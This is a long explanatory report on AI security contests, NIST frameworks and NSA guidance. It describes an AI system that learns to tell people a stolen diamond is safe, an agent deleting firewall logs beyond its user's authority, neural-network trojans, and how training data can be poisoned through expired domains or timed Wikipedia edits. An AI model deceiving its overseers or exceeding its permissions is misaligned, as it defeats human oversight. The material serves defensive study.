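DARPA waited seven years before starting a successor, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), in 2023 with ARPA-H, a federal health research agency. This time the machines worked on the source code of real open-source software, written in C or Java, that hospitals and other critical services depend on. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, describes the earlier contest as a proof of concept on a contrived computer architecture.

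The organisers still planted most of the flaws. They based these on old flaws but wrote new versions, since the originals might have been in a language model's training data. A machine earned up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw, up to 6 for a patch, and up to 1 for judging whether another tool's warning was correct. Linking these findings correctly could add up to 7 points, and linking them wrongly could subtract up to 7. Late submissions earned less, and a high share of incorrect submissions reduced the total. A team that did nothing would have scored nothing. The AIxCC (2025) scoring guide also had a rule against gaming the scoring algorithm.

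Forty-two teams entered, and seven advanced from the semifinal in August 2024. In the final a year later, the teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 in credits for language models.

All seven teams combined language models with *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. In *SoK*, the most detailed study of the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested fuzzing alone and found that it caught 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Many of the Java programs read structured files such as spreadsheets, and random changes rarely produce a valid file. A language model can read the source code, work out the format, and write a short script that generates a valid file containing dangerous data. Six of the seven teams' systems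 each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed.

Teams relied on language models to different degrees. One used them for little more than producing starting inputs for its fuzzers. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, which came third, told *Infosecurity Magazine* that his team's system would still work without its non-AI parts.

Together the machines found 54 of the planted flaws, or 86 percent, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They patched 43, or 68 percent of those planted and 80 percent of those found. At the semifinal they had found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent. They also found flaws that nobody had planted, of which DARPA initially counted 18, with 11 patches, all for Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with 12 patched.

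DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task, which Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) described as far below the cost of human labour. But DARPA counted any successful submission as a "task", including a correct verdict on another tool's warning. The AIxCC results slides give total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. If DARPA divided the $359,000 by the number of successful submissions, there were about 2,400, which is only possible if many were duplicates. Dividing the same total by the 43 planted flaws that the systems patched gives about $8,300 per flaw. That overstates the cost for a single system, because seven teams were doing the same work, but it is closer to what a software maintainer would want to know.

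Team Atlanta, with members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits, a small New York company, won $3 million with 219.4, and Theori won $1.5 million with 210.7. Theori would have come second without the penalty for wrong submissions.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of Team Atlanta's lead to reliability. The two runners-up stopped scoring partway through, probably because compiled test files for Wireshark, a network analysis program, filled about a terabyte of disk. Another machine ran out of memory and ended the contest with more than 1,200 demonstrations of the same flaw. Many of the researchers belonged to Team Atlanta, but this explanation is hardly self-serving, and it suggests that the scores are a poor guide to which techniques were best.

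### What the prizes caused

The first contest brought in people DARPA would otherwise have missed. Shellphish had been too busy to apply for DARPA's funded track. A few students then built an entry for the open qualifying round in two and a half weeks, and the $750,000 they won for qualifying paid for Mechanical Phish. The team released the whole system and greatly improved angr, a free tool for analysing binaries. Shellphish was also a finalist in 2025. This fits DARPA's stated aim of creating a lasting research community, though one team is weak evidence.

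The AI Cyber Challenge's effect is harder to isolate. The share of planted flaws found more than doubled between the semifinal and the final, but commercial language models improved over the same year, and the competition's rules and budgets changed. The semifinal, for example, counted a patch only if the same machine had also triggered the flaw.

DARPA did not enter a simple system of its own for comparison, so Zhang and colleagues tried to supply one afterwards. For each of the 63 flaws, they gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming tool, an input that triggered the flaw. Running on a model that had been available to the teams, it correctly patched 33. They concluded that a system that did only basic fuzzing and patching, but did it reliably, would have finished in the top three. So the abilities behind roughly half the results already existed, and the teams' main contribution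 was making everything work together for six days without supervision.

By early 2026 general-purpose models were finding flaws at scale without any of this machinery. The best known, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, set off that summer's policy dispute. AI companies had strong commercial reasons to build models that understand code, and a model that can repair a program can usually find what is wrong with it. The ability would almost certainly have arrived at about the same time without the prizes. Kathleen Fisher, who had earlier run HACMS, told Nextgov that the contest had "fundamentally changed our understanding" of automatic repair. It may have done so for many people in the field, but the models' progress would have changed their minds within a year.

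The prizes paid for things that companies had less reason to provide. Teams had to release their code to collect their winnings. Four of the seven systems were public on the day of the result, and the other three came out later. Volunteers who maintain open-source software received free reports of real flaws, some with patches, and outsiders got a detailed record of what had failed and why.

Use of the released code has been slower. The systems were built for rented computing clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per project, which few volunteers have. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for teams that fitted their technology into real software, and OSS-CRS, a Georgia Tech project, is developing a common interface so that maintainers can run and combine the systems. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to make future systems simpler. They also argue that models still report flaws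 that don't exist, so the older tools remain useful for confirming findings. This seems right for any model, because a maintainer with a hundred AI-written bug reports needs to know which ones can crash the program.

### Automatic checks and AI assurance

Both contests worked because a computer could score them. If an input crashes a program, anyone can rerun the program with that input and see the crash, regardless of who found it or how. This allowed DARPA to accept entries from unknown students as readily as from defence contractors. As with other tests, though, failing to find a flaw is only weak evidence that there isn't one. In 2016 the machines failed to break 62 sets of programs that had flaws.

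Checking patches is harder. The organisers could confirm that a patch stopped the known attacks and that the program still passed its tests, but those tests didn't cover everything the program should do. Two experts reviewed 53 of Claude Code's patches that had passed every automatic check and found that 20 were wrong. Some patches for endless loops just set an arbitrary limit on repetitions. A patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The best teams in the contest did better, but around a fifth of their submitted patches were still wrong.

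Some problems in AI assurance have a check as good as the one for crashes. One is finding a *trojan*, a hidden trigger that makes a neural network misbehave. For example, a network that reads road signs might work normally except on signs with a certain sticker. For the Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2022, the organisers trained many networks and planted trojans in some of them. Entrants gave each network a suspicion score, and a program compared the scores with the answer key. The result was the probability that a randomly chosen network with a trojan scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give about 0.5.

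The organisers know which networks contain trojans only because they planted them, and a real attacker might hide one differently. AIxCC's planted flaws had the same weakness, but its systems could also be tested on real flaws. A trojan detector that gives only a suspicion score can't be checked this way on a real network. It must also find the trigger, so that anyone can show the network the sticker and see how it responds.

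Other problems have no such check. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, offered prizes for a way to train an AI model to report what it knows even when people can't tell whether its report is true. In the group's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but if people reward it for answers that look right to them, it may learn to say that the diamond is safe. No program can score a solution, because the cases that matter are those where the judges don't know the answer. Instead, researchers read 197 proposals and tried to think of a situation in which each would fail. They paid $274,000 for promising ideas, but nobody solved the problem.

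Organisers can sometimes turn a problem of the second kind into one of the first. For example, they could train a model to conceal a particular fact and ask entrants to find it. A computer can score their answers, but a method that uncovers planted secrets may fail on a model that has learned to deceive without anyone intending it.

An AI contest would also need its own version of the availability score. If the score counted only harmful answers, a chatbot that refused every request would win. A computer can count refusals, but a person often has to decide which were justified.

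## The NIST Cybersecurity Framework and the AI frameworks modelled on it, 2013–2026

Keeping an organisation secure involves finding and repairing software flaws, but also knowing which computers it owns, installing the repairs, keeping backups, and deciding who calls whom when an attack succeeds. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework presents tasks like these as results that any organisation can aim for. NIST later used the same structure for a framework on the risks of AI.

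### How NIST wrote the framework

The framework began as a substitute for a 2012 Senate bill on security standards for critical infrastructure. The bill's sponsors made the standards voluntary to win votes, but the US Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill, and it failed. On 12 February 2013 President Obama signed Executive Order 13636, directing NIST to lead the development of a voluntary framework based on industry standards and good practice. NIST held five public workshops that year and issued version 1.0 on 12 February 2014.

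The Orange Book had not matched what commercial buyers wanted. This time the likely users helped draft the framework, which mostly organised standards they already knew. In December 2014 Congress wrote NIST's role into law and told GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, to review the framework regularly. NIST released version 1.1 in 2018 and version 2.0 in February 2024.

### What it contains

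The core of version 2.0 has six functions, divided into 22 categories and 106 subcategories. Each subcategory is a short description of an outcome.

| Function | Subcategories | Example of an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 31 | Managers have stated how much risk they will accept |
| Identify | 21 | The organisation has a list of its hardware |
| Protect | 22 | Only authorised people can open files |
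| Detect | 11 | Staff monitor the network for signs of an attack |
| Respond | 13 | Staff contain an attack |
| Recover | 8 | Staff check that backups are intact before using them |

Version 2.0 added the Govern function, which takes some of its content from the older functions. NIST (2024) states that the framework's outcomes "are not a checklist of actions to perform", because the right actions depend on the organisation.

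An organisation applies the core by writing two *profiles*. The current profile lists the outcomes the organisation achieves now, and the target profile lists the outcomes it wants. The differences between them become a list of work to do. An industry can also publish a shared profile as a starting point for its members.

Four *tiers* describe how rigorously an organisation manages risk. At Tier 1 (Partial), staff deal with problems case by case. At Tier 4 (Adaptive), the organisation keeps changing its practices in response to experience and new threats. Each organisation picks its own tier and nobody has to confirm it, so the tiers are not grades like those of the Orange Book. NIST encourages a higher tier only where the risks, outside requirements or a comparison of costs and benefits justify it.

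The framework also has *informative references*, which link subcategories to more detailed documents. One such document is NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of more than 1,000 *controls*, or specific safeguards.

### One subcategory in a small hospital

Suppose a hospital with 25 beds and two IT employees keeps its patient records on one server. Criminals could encrypt the records with ransomware and demand money for the key. The hospital wants to be able to restore the records without paying. The framework leads from this goal to a concrete safeguard in five steps.

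1. The function is Protect.
2. The category is Data Security, with the code PR.DS.
3. The subcategory is PR.DS-11: "Backups of data are created, protected, maintained, and tested".
4. The examples for this subcategory, as listed in Cloudaware's *PR.DS-11*, include testing at least once a year that backups can be restored, and keeping some copies offline and in another place.
5. One of the linked controls is CP-9 in Special Publication 800-53. According to the text in STIGViewer's *System Backup*, it requires backups of users' data, of the system's own software and settings, and of its documentation, and it requires protection for the copies.

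CP-9 has blanks for what to copy and how often. The hospital might fill them in with "the patient records server" and "every four hours". To check whether the hospital does this, an auditor can look at last night's log and ask an employee to restore one patient's file on a spare computer.

In its current profile, the hospital might state that it copies the records every night to a disk on the same network and has never tried to restore them. Ransomware could encrypt that disk along with the server. The target profile might add an offline copy every night and a test restore every three months. The hospital then knows it has to buy more disks, assign someone to swap them, and set aside four afternoons a year for the tests.

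The subcategory includes testing, but the basic CP-9 control it references does not. The catalogue puts testing in a separate enhancement, CP-9(1). A hospital that implemented only the basic control could therefore have years of backups that nobody had ever tried to restore.

### How many organisations use it

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) examined the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, each of which has one or two federal agencies responsible for helping it with security. The agencies for only three sectors had determined how many organisations used the framework. Those for four others had begun to do so, and those for the remaining nine, including healthcare, had done nothing to find out.

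The figures that the agencies did collect measure rather different things.

| Group | What the agency counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contracts, excluding off-the-shelf products, June 2020 | Contracts with a clause requiring NIST's rules for sensitive information | About 95 percent |
| 264 water utilities eligible for a voluntary assessment, October 2021 | Utilities that had adopted the framework | 146 |
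| Energy companies (poll sent to 145 experts at 77 companies) | Respondents who reported using the framework | 71 percent, most of them alongside an Energy Department model |
| Small and medium-sized IT businesses, late 2019 | Businesses that reported using the framework, alone or with others | 63 of the 100 that replied |
| About 350 representatives of food and agriculture organisations | Use of the framework | Too few replies to be useful |

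None of these figures is a good estimate for a whole sector. A contract clause doesn't show that the contractor complies with it, and the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that the department did not always check compliance. GAO gives 146 as both the number of water utilities that adopted the framework and the number that requested and received an assessment, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may have counted every volunteer as an adopter. The IT businesses that replied were probably more interested in security than those that didn't.

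In 2018 GAO recommended that the nine responsible agencies develop ways to measure adoption of the framework, but GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) reported that most had not. The agencies had some excuse, because companies that use a voluntary framework have no duty to tell anyone. GAO's earlier *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) says that organisations might not use the framework because they lack money or skilled staff, have more urgent priorities, or must follow other rules that make adoption harder.

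### Whether it reduces harm

Evidence that organisations use the framework does not show that it works, since a hospital can write both profiles, hold meetings about them and still lose its records. GAO found even less evidence of effect than of use. Twelve organisations told GAO about improvements from using the framework, such as identifying risks and adopting common standards, according to MeriTalk's *Critical Infrastructure Agencies Must Fully Adopt NIST Cyber Framework GAO Says*. These reports are useful, but they are users' own accounts of better procedures. GAO wrote in 2020 that the extent of better protection "will be largely unknown" until the agencies reported improvements across whole sectors, as quoted in Industrial Cyber's *GAO says agencies must fully adopt NIST framework for critical infrastructure protection*.

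Two years later, agencies had identified improvements in two sectors. The more concrete result came from EPA, which found that the 146 water utilities had increased their use of recommended controls by about 32 percent (GAO). EPA had no comparison group, and utilities that volunteer for an assessment may have been about to improve anyway. EPA also didn't measure whether the added controls stopped any attacks.

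Insurance records come closer to measuring harm. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh compared clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. It found that organisations with automated *hardening*, which keeps computers in a secure configuration, were about one-sixth as likely to have an incident as those without it. This is a correlation, and it concerns a single safeguard. A company can use the framework without hardening its computers, so the result is weak evidence of the framework's overall effect.

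A study that only compared breaches at users and non-users of the framework could easily mislead. Suppose two groups of 100 hospitals each suffer 20 intrusions in a year. The group that uses the framework monitors its networks better and discovers 16, while the other discovers 8. In the records, the framework appears to have doubled the number of breaches. The comparison could also be biased in the framework's favour, because rich hospitals are more likely to use it and would have had fewer breaches anyway. A convincing study would follow similar organisations before and after they adopted the framework and count something hard to overlook, such as days when a hospital had to turn patients away.

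### How a voluntary text gained force

Other institutions have attached consequences to the framework and the documents it refers to. In 2017 Executive Order 13800 required federal agencies to use the framework to manage their risks. A year later the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security rated 71 of 96 agencies as "at risk" or "high risk", partly because they had not fully adopted the framework.

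Defence contractors face stricter rules. The contract clause in the table above requires them to follow Special Publication 800-171, a set of NIST requirements that the Pentagon has matched to the framework's functions. A contractor that claims payment while misreporting its compliance may have to pay damages for fraud. In 2025 the Massachusetts company MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle such allegations. It had reported a score of 104 out of 110 to the Pentagon, but a consultant working for the company later put the true score at −142.

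Insurers seem to care more about particular safeguards than about the framework. On application forms, they typically ask whether a company tests its backups or requires employees to use multifactor authentication. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an Illinois electronics manufacturer that had overstated its use of multifactor authentication. The two sides agreed to void the policy.

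Legislators have also given courts and regulators reasons to consider the framework. Under an Ohio law of 2018, a company that reasonably conforms to it, or to another listed standard, has a defence against some lawsuits after a data breach. A federal law of 2021 requires the Department of Health and Human Services, when fining a hospital over a breach, to consider whether the hospital had followed recognised security practices, such as those in NIST's framework, for the previous 12 months. Federal health privacy rules already require our small hospital to back up electronic patient records. The 2021 law also gives it a financial reason to keep the logs of its restore tests.

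These incentives help a security manager who needs a budget. They also reward good paperwork, and they require judges to decide whether a company conforms to a document that NIST wrote as a flexible guide.

### Three adaptations for AI

NIST has reused its cybersecurity documents for AI in three ways.

| Document | What it reuses | What it changes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Functions, categories, subcategories and profiles | New functions, no tiers, and a focus on harm to people and society | Version 1.0 published in January 2023 |
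| Cyber AI Profile | The Cybersecurity Framework's own functions and subcategories | Comments on how AI affects each subcategory | Preliminary draft of December 2025; NIST was revising it in spring 2026 |
| Control overlays for securing AI systems | Controls from Special Publication 800-53 | A selection of controls adapted to each type of AI system | In development in January 2026 |

**The AI Risk Management Framework.** Congress asked for this framework in a 2020 law, and NIST spent 18 months drafting it. Its four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) contain 72 subcategories. Like the Cybersecurity Framework, it was drafted in public, is voluntary and covers organisations of every size.

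The biggest change is that the AI framework also aims to protect other people from harm that an organisation's system may do when nobody has attacked it, whereas the Cybersecurity Framework deals mainly with threats to the organisation's own computers and data. Suppose the hospital wants a language model to summarise patients' notes for nurses at the change of shift. Under Map, staff would work out who relies on the summaries and what could go wrong, such as a missing allergy. Under Measure, they might compare 500 summaries with the original notes. Under Manage, they would decide whether to accept the error rate, make nurses check allergies themselves, or drop the idea. Govern covers who makes that decision.

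In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which lists 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions. A Texas AI law, in effect since January 2026, gives companies a defence if they substantially comply with this profile, much as Ohio's law does for cybersecurity. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* slides (January 2026) still list the framework among the agency's current projects.

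The Cyber AI Profile goes through the Cybersecurity Framework's subcategories from three angles: securing AI systems, using AI in defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Security managers had told NIST that they had full workloads and would benefit from priorities, so the preliminary draft gave each subcategory a priority from 1 to 3 for each angle.

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, and many readers found the ratings unclear. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for an April meeting, NIST says it would prefer to drop them because a hospital and a shop have different priorities, the ratings could conflict with those in other profiles, and they would soon be out of date. These are good reasons not to have one ranking for everybody. But without any ranking, a hospital with two IT employees could face up to 318 entries (106 subcategories from three angles) with no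 advice on where to start. NIST replies that the explanations in each entry will help organisations set their own priorities.

Another dispute concerns the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the draft used wherever NIST saw no considerations specific to AI. NIST's example is encryption, which works the same way for a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) as for any other stored file. Some commenters objected that language models have weaknesses that standard controls don't cover, such as prompts that manipulate the model. NIST now prefers the more modest-sounding "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", but would still define it to mean that existing security work is sufficient for AI systems in those cases, which is a stronger claim than a failure to identify problems can support.

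NIST took written comments until 15 May 2026. It planned to publish a full public draft and hold a third workshop before the final version.

A control overlay adapts controls from NIST's catalogue to one kind of system. NIST lists overlays for AI agents, language models, and systems that predict or classify. The catalogue's "least privilege" control limits each user or program to the access it needs for its task. An overlay for agents might specify that an agent sorting a doctor's email may move messages but not delete or send them. An auditor could check that as easily as a backup log. The overlays could therefore give AI systems requirements as checkable as those CP-9 sets for backups, at least for ordinary security.

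### A proposal for frontier AI

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes extending this approach to catastrophes, such as terrorists using AI to develop a biological weapon. It starts from the principle that no single defence is good enough. In 1961, for example, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. Three of the four safety mechanisms on one of them failed, and only a simple switch prevented an explosion.

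They recommend three ways of looking for gaps in a company's defences. The functional approach uses the AI Risk Management Framework to list everything a developer should be doing. The lifecycle approach assigns safety work to each stage of a model's development, from planning and data collection to monitoring after release, so that developers deal with problems early. The threat-based approach lists the techniques that attackers use, and can build on ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems from the research organisation MITRE. Each approach can leave gaps that another covers. For instance, the threat-based approach doesn't cover accidents, and the lifecycle approach may leave out company-wide matters such as staff training.

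Ee and colleagues suggest starting with the functional approach, because NIST has already done much of the work. A developer would pick the most important subcategories, using guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, and apply several independent safeguards to each. For example, if three tests each miss 10 percent of dangerous behaviours, and their failures are unrelated, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. But if the teams running them all work from the same list of dangers, every test will miss anything not on the list, and the combined figure may be close to 10 percent.

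The group also applied its method to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. It found little in them about internal governance, reviews that could stop a release if the risks were too high, or monitoring and responding to incidents after release. This is a good argument for using frameworks, because such gaps are easy to overlook in a list of promises that each sound sensible.

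The researchers conceded that the AI Risk Management Framework does not focus on frontier models or their worst risks. They asked NIST or an industry body to write a catalogue of controls for frontier AI, comparable to Special Publication 800-53. NIST's overlays meet part of that request. But the overlays adapt security controls, and a model that is secure against intruders can still give a legitimate user dangerous help.

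### Whether a framework can show that a model is safe

Under Measure 2.6 of the AI framework, an organisation demonstrates that an AI system is safe and that its remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance. The subcategory for the hospital's backups led to a control that an auditor could check by restoring a file. Measure 2.6 leads to no comparable check for a general-purpose model, because there is no agreed test of whether such a model is safe and the organisation sets its own tolerance. CAISI tests some models for particular dangerous skills, but a developer can use the framework without such a test.

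Suppose two companies each hire outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour, record the results and have an executive approve the release. One company's model gives usable instructions for a weapon in 1 of 100 attempts, and the other's in 1 of 100,000. If each executive considers the result tolerable, the two companies could write the same profile. Someone who reads only the profiles would learn that both companies had a sensible process, but not that one model was a thousand times more likely to give those instructions.

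The Cybersecurity Framework can't show that a hospital's network is secure either. This limit matters less in cybersecurity because security teams can also draw on thousands of detailed controls and decades of experience with attacks, far more than AI developers have.

Defenders of frameworks reply that a common process has to come before measurement. Ee and colleagues similarly argue that broad coverage is a precondition for deep defences, because a company has to know its gaps before it can decide where to put the most protection. Measures such as clear responsibility and staff training also help against unforeseen dangers, for which no test exists. A test result is useless if nobody in the company has the authority to act on it. A shared vocabulary also helps, because companies can't compare results if they mean different things by "evaluation" or "incident".

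This reply is right about the order, but the Cybersecurity Framework's history gives little reason to expect measurement soon. NIST published the framework in February 2014 and did not launch its measurement programme for information security until September 2020. In 2022 the responsible agencies still couldn't say how many organisations used the framework in most sectors, let alone whether it worked. With the same delay, a programme to measure the AI framework's effects would begin in August 2029, but AI companies now release new frontier models every few months.

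## NSA's published security guidance and its extension to AI, 2019–2026

NIST's frameworks describe results that suit any organisation, while NSA's advice covers particular technologies and attackers. NSA had issued guides to configuring Windows and other products since about 2001, but after the 2016 merger it no longer had a division devoted to defence. On 1 October 2019 it opened a Cybersecurity Directorate under Anne Neuberger, which put defenders and the analysts who follow foreign hackers under one leader. Part of its job was to publish more of what NSA knew, in unclassified form and soon enough to be useful.

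NSA had to regain some trust after 2017, when an unknown group published attack tools stolen from the agency. One tool exploited a Windows flaw that NSA had reportedly kept secret for about five years. Within weeks, North Korean hackers used the tool in WannaCry, a self-spreading program that disrupted British hospitals. In January 2020 the new directorate instead told Microsoft about a flaw that let attackers pass off malicious software as a trusted company's, and allowed Microsoft to credit NSA with finding it. Outsiders still don't know how many other flaws the agency keeps secret.

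In 2020 the directorate added a Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which offers defence contractors free services, including one that blocks connections to known malicious websites. The center also works with internet and security companies, because warning one company can protect thousands of its customers.

Most of NSA's published advice is in *cybersecurity information sheets*, which run from a few pages to about thirty. NSA often writes them with CISA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. By December 2026, NSA's public list of sheets, advisories and reports filled 19 web pages, with 15 titles on the first.

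### The advice on memory-safe languages

On 10 November 2022, NSA announced one of its best-known guidance sheets (NSA, 2022). The revised seven-page version, *Software Memory Safety* (NSA, 2023), concerns the choice of programming language. In C, programmers must prevent buffer overflows themselves. Memory-safe languages such as Java check for them automatically and stop with an error. Rust also refuses to compile most code that could use memory after releasing it.

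NSA relied mainly on evidence from two companies. Microsoft had reported that memory errors caused 70 percent of its vulnerabilities from 2006 to 2018, and Google had found a similar share in its Chrome browser. Both had written much of this software in C and C++, so the figure doesn't apply to all software, and it counts flaws rather than break-ins. The figures are still good evidence for NSA's narrow claim, because the companies were reporting their own mistakes and published the results.

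NSA advised organisations to "consider making a strategic shift" to memory-safe languages when possible. For code that stays in C, it recommended running several analysis tools and turning on protections that make a program's memory layout hard to predict. It acknowledged that safe languages can be slower, that programmers need retraining, and that a program in a safe language can still call an old library written in C.

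Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, objected that NSA had lumped C and C++ together and ignored some 30 years of work on making C++ safer. In the Ada newsgroup post *NSA Releases Guidance on How to Protect Against Software Memory Safety Issues*, Jerry (2022) complained that NSA's examples of safe languages left out Ada, which the Pentagon had commissioned. The 2023 revision of the guidance includes Ada.

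The sheet is not binding. NSA wrote it as part of its responsibility for national security systems and defence contractors, but let anyone share it. The agencies followed it with *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps*, a joint document that asked manufacturers to plan how they would eliminate memory errors, as described in SoS-VO's *US and International Partners Issue Recommendations to Secure Software Products*. CISA later urged manufacturers to publish such plans by the start of 2026. NSA also lists a second sheet on memory-safe languages, dated June 2025.

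The best evidence that the advice works comes from Google, which wrote more and more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages. Memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. But Google began this before NSA published its advice, so the decline is poor evidence that NSA persuaded anyone.

The sheet is a good example of advice that readers can trust despite NSA's conflict of interest, because the sheet's evidence was public and NSA's spies stand to lose if foreign software has fewer memory errors.

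### Orders, advice and secret knowledge

CNSA 2.0 and the NSA director's directives bind national security systems, but information sheets are advisory even for those systems. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), which announced the agencies' advice on AI data, only "encouraged" readers, including owners of national security systems, to review it.

Binding directives also have exceptions. In early 2026 Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, then the nominee for NSA director, answered senators' written questions (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd*). Senator Mark Warner asked about military commands that neglect security and cite their missions as the reason. Rudd promised to put security first. He also wrote that his own command in the Pacific had followed directives "to the maximum possible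 extent that also meets critical mission objectives", and had otherwise obtained exceptions or more time.

Voluntary advice can gain some force from outside the agency that issued it, as NIST's framework did. A lawyer writing in Open Legal Blog Archive (2025) suggests that American courts might treat the 2025 sheet on AI data as a minimum standard, and that companies should consider it when they draft contracts.

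NSA knows from its intelligence work what foreign attackers are doing now, and NIST lacks this knowledge. In August 2020, NSA and the FBI published a description of Drovorub, a secret Russian military hacking tool for Linux computers, with instructions for detecting it. In September 2026, NSA listed an advisory on Chinese companies conducting "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American AI companies. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, which can copy some of that other model's abilities without anyone stealing a file. NSA also shares information about foreign threats directly with AI companies, according to Rudd's answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence.

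Readers can check only part of such a warning. For example, an administrator can search a server for the traces of Drovorub that NSA described, but has to trust NSA's attribution of the malware to Russian military intelligence.

### The AI Security Center's guidance

NSA set up its AI Security Center inside the Cybersecurity Directorate in 2023. MeriTalk reported that the centre was meant to promote secure AI in national security systems and among defence contractors. Congress has since written the centre into law. The centre's tasks include advising on threats to AI systems and on protecting AI technology from theft by foreign governments. Since June 2026, the NSA director has also had the power to designate models as dangerous, which is separate from this advisory work.

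**Secure deployment, April 2024.** The centre's first sheet, NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), is for organisations that run a model built by someone else on their own computers. A contractor that followed it would, among other things:

- inspect the model in a separate, secure environment before running it on the company's network, since a downloaded model can contain malicious code;
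- store the weights in encrypted form, with the keys in a tamper-resistant device, and require two people to act together to reach them;
- run the model in a sandbox, so that an attacker who captures it can't easily reach other systems;
- record a digital fingerprint of each version, log inputs and outputs, and keep an earlier version ready in case an update goes wrong;
- hire outside experts to try to break in.

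Almost all of this is ordinary security practice. Andrew Bolster of the software company Synopsys told Professional Security that the sheet continued a trend of "doubling down on existing secure software development processes". NSA itself wrote that "AI systems are software systems". The old advice is more urgent for AI, though, because a company can change its passwords after a theft but can't recall stolen weights.

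NSA's *AI Data Security* (May 2025), written with CISA, the FBI and three allied agencies, lists ten practices, including encryption, access controls, digital signatures and records of where data came from. It also explains how an outsider can *poison* training data, or alter it so that a model learns something false or harmful.

Some large image collections contain only web addresses and captions. If a website's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and put different pictures at the listed addresses. Anyone who later downloads the collection gets the attacker's pictures. Drawing on research from 2023, the agencies estimate that buying enough domain names for an effective attack costs about $1,000, and in some cases as little as $60.

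A simple remedy is for whoever compiles the list to publish a fingerprint of each picture with its address. The downloader computes the fingerprint again and discards any picture that doesn't match. This catches pictures replaced after the list was compiled, but not those that were already harmful when the compiler first saw them.

Wikipedia publishes copies of its contents twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make false edits just before a copy is made and hope nobody corrects them in time. The researchers estimated that attackers could poison up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia could make this harder by copying its pages in random order or holding back new edits until someone has reviewed them.

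Text and images collected from the open web have no trusted original to compare with. The agencies suggest accepting a picture and caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. But they call filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and prescribe no exact method. Their rule of thumb is that a sudden change in a model's performance suggests an attack, while a slow decline suggests that the world has changed since training. This is a reasonable first guess, but a patient attacker could make the change slowly.

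The next major document was the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (April 2026), co-authored by NSA, CISA and the Canadian, British and New Zealand agencies. It deals with AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks with little supervision. In one of its examples, an agent that installs security updates has permission to change any file. An employee asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the employee had no authority to delete logs, and evidence of an intrusion may disappear.

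The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, the fewest permissions its task allows, and credentials that expire when the task is done. Agents should be unable to alter their logs. A person should approve any action that is high-stakes or hard to reverse, and the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Organisations should start with low-risk tasks and extend an agent's freedom gradually.

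**AI-assisted intrusion, September 2026.** In *Best Practices for Cyber Hygiene*, NSA (2026) warned that foreign hackers were using AI to automate intrusions, and advised defenders to start with familiar measures. WaterISAC's *NSA Releases Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene to Counter AI-Enhanced Targeting* (2026) lists the immediate steps as taking an inventory of the network, using login methods that resist phishing, and installing updates promptly. Later steps include dividing the network into separate parts and monitoring it continuously.

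The list is familiar because AI-driven attacks often use the same openings as human ones, only faster. Suppose attackers need 30 days to exploit a flaw after its patch is released, and a company takes 14 days to install the patch. The company has 16 days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the company is exposed for 12 days. The advice to install updates is still right, but a schedule that was safe before may now be too slow.

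There is little public evidence that anyone has followed any of these four documents. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, passed on the September sheet within a week, which shows only that the advice reached its readers. GAO did count some users of NIST's framework. A similar study of these documents could ask contractors whether one administrator can open the model weights alone, and then test their answers by having someone attempt it.

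### Protecting the model and controlling what it does

Security advice applies almost unchanged to an AI system's weights, data and servers, because for this purpose the model is a valuable file on a computer that someone wants to attack, but it is less useful when the problem is the model's own behaviour.

| What goes wrong | Main advice | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights | Encrypt them and require two people for access | Whether one person can get in alone |
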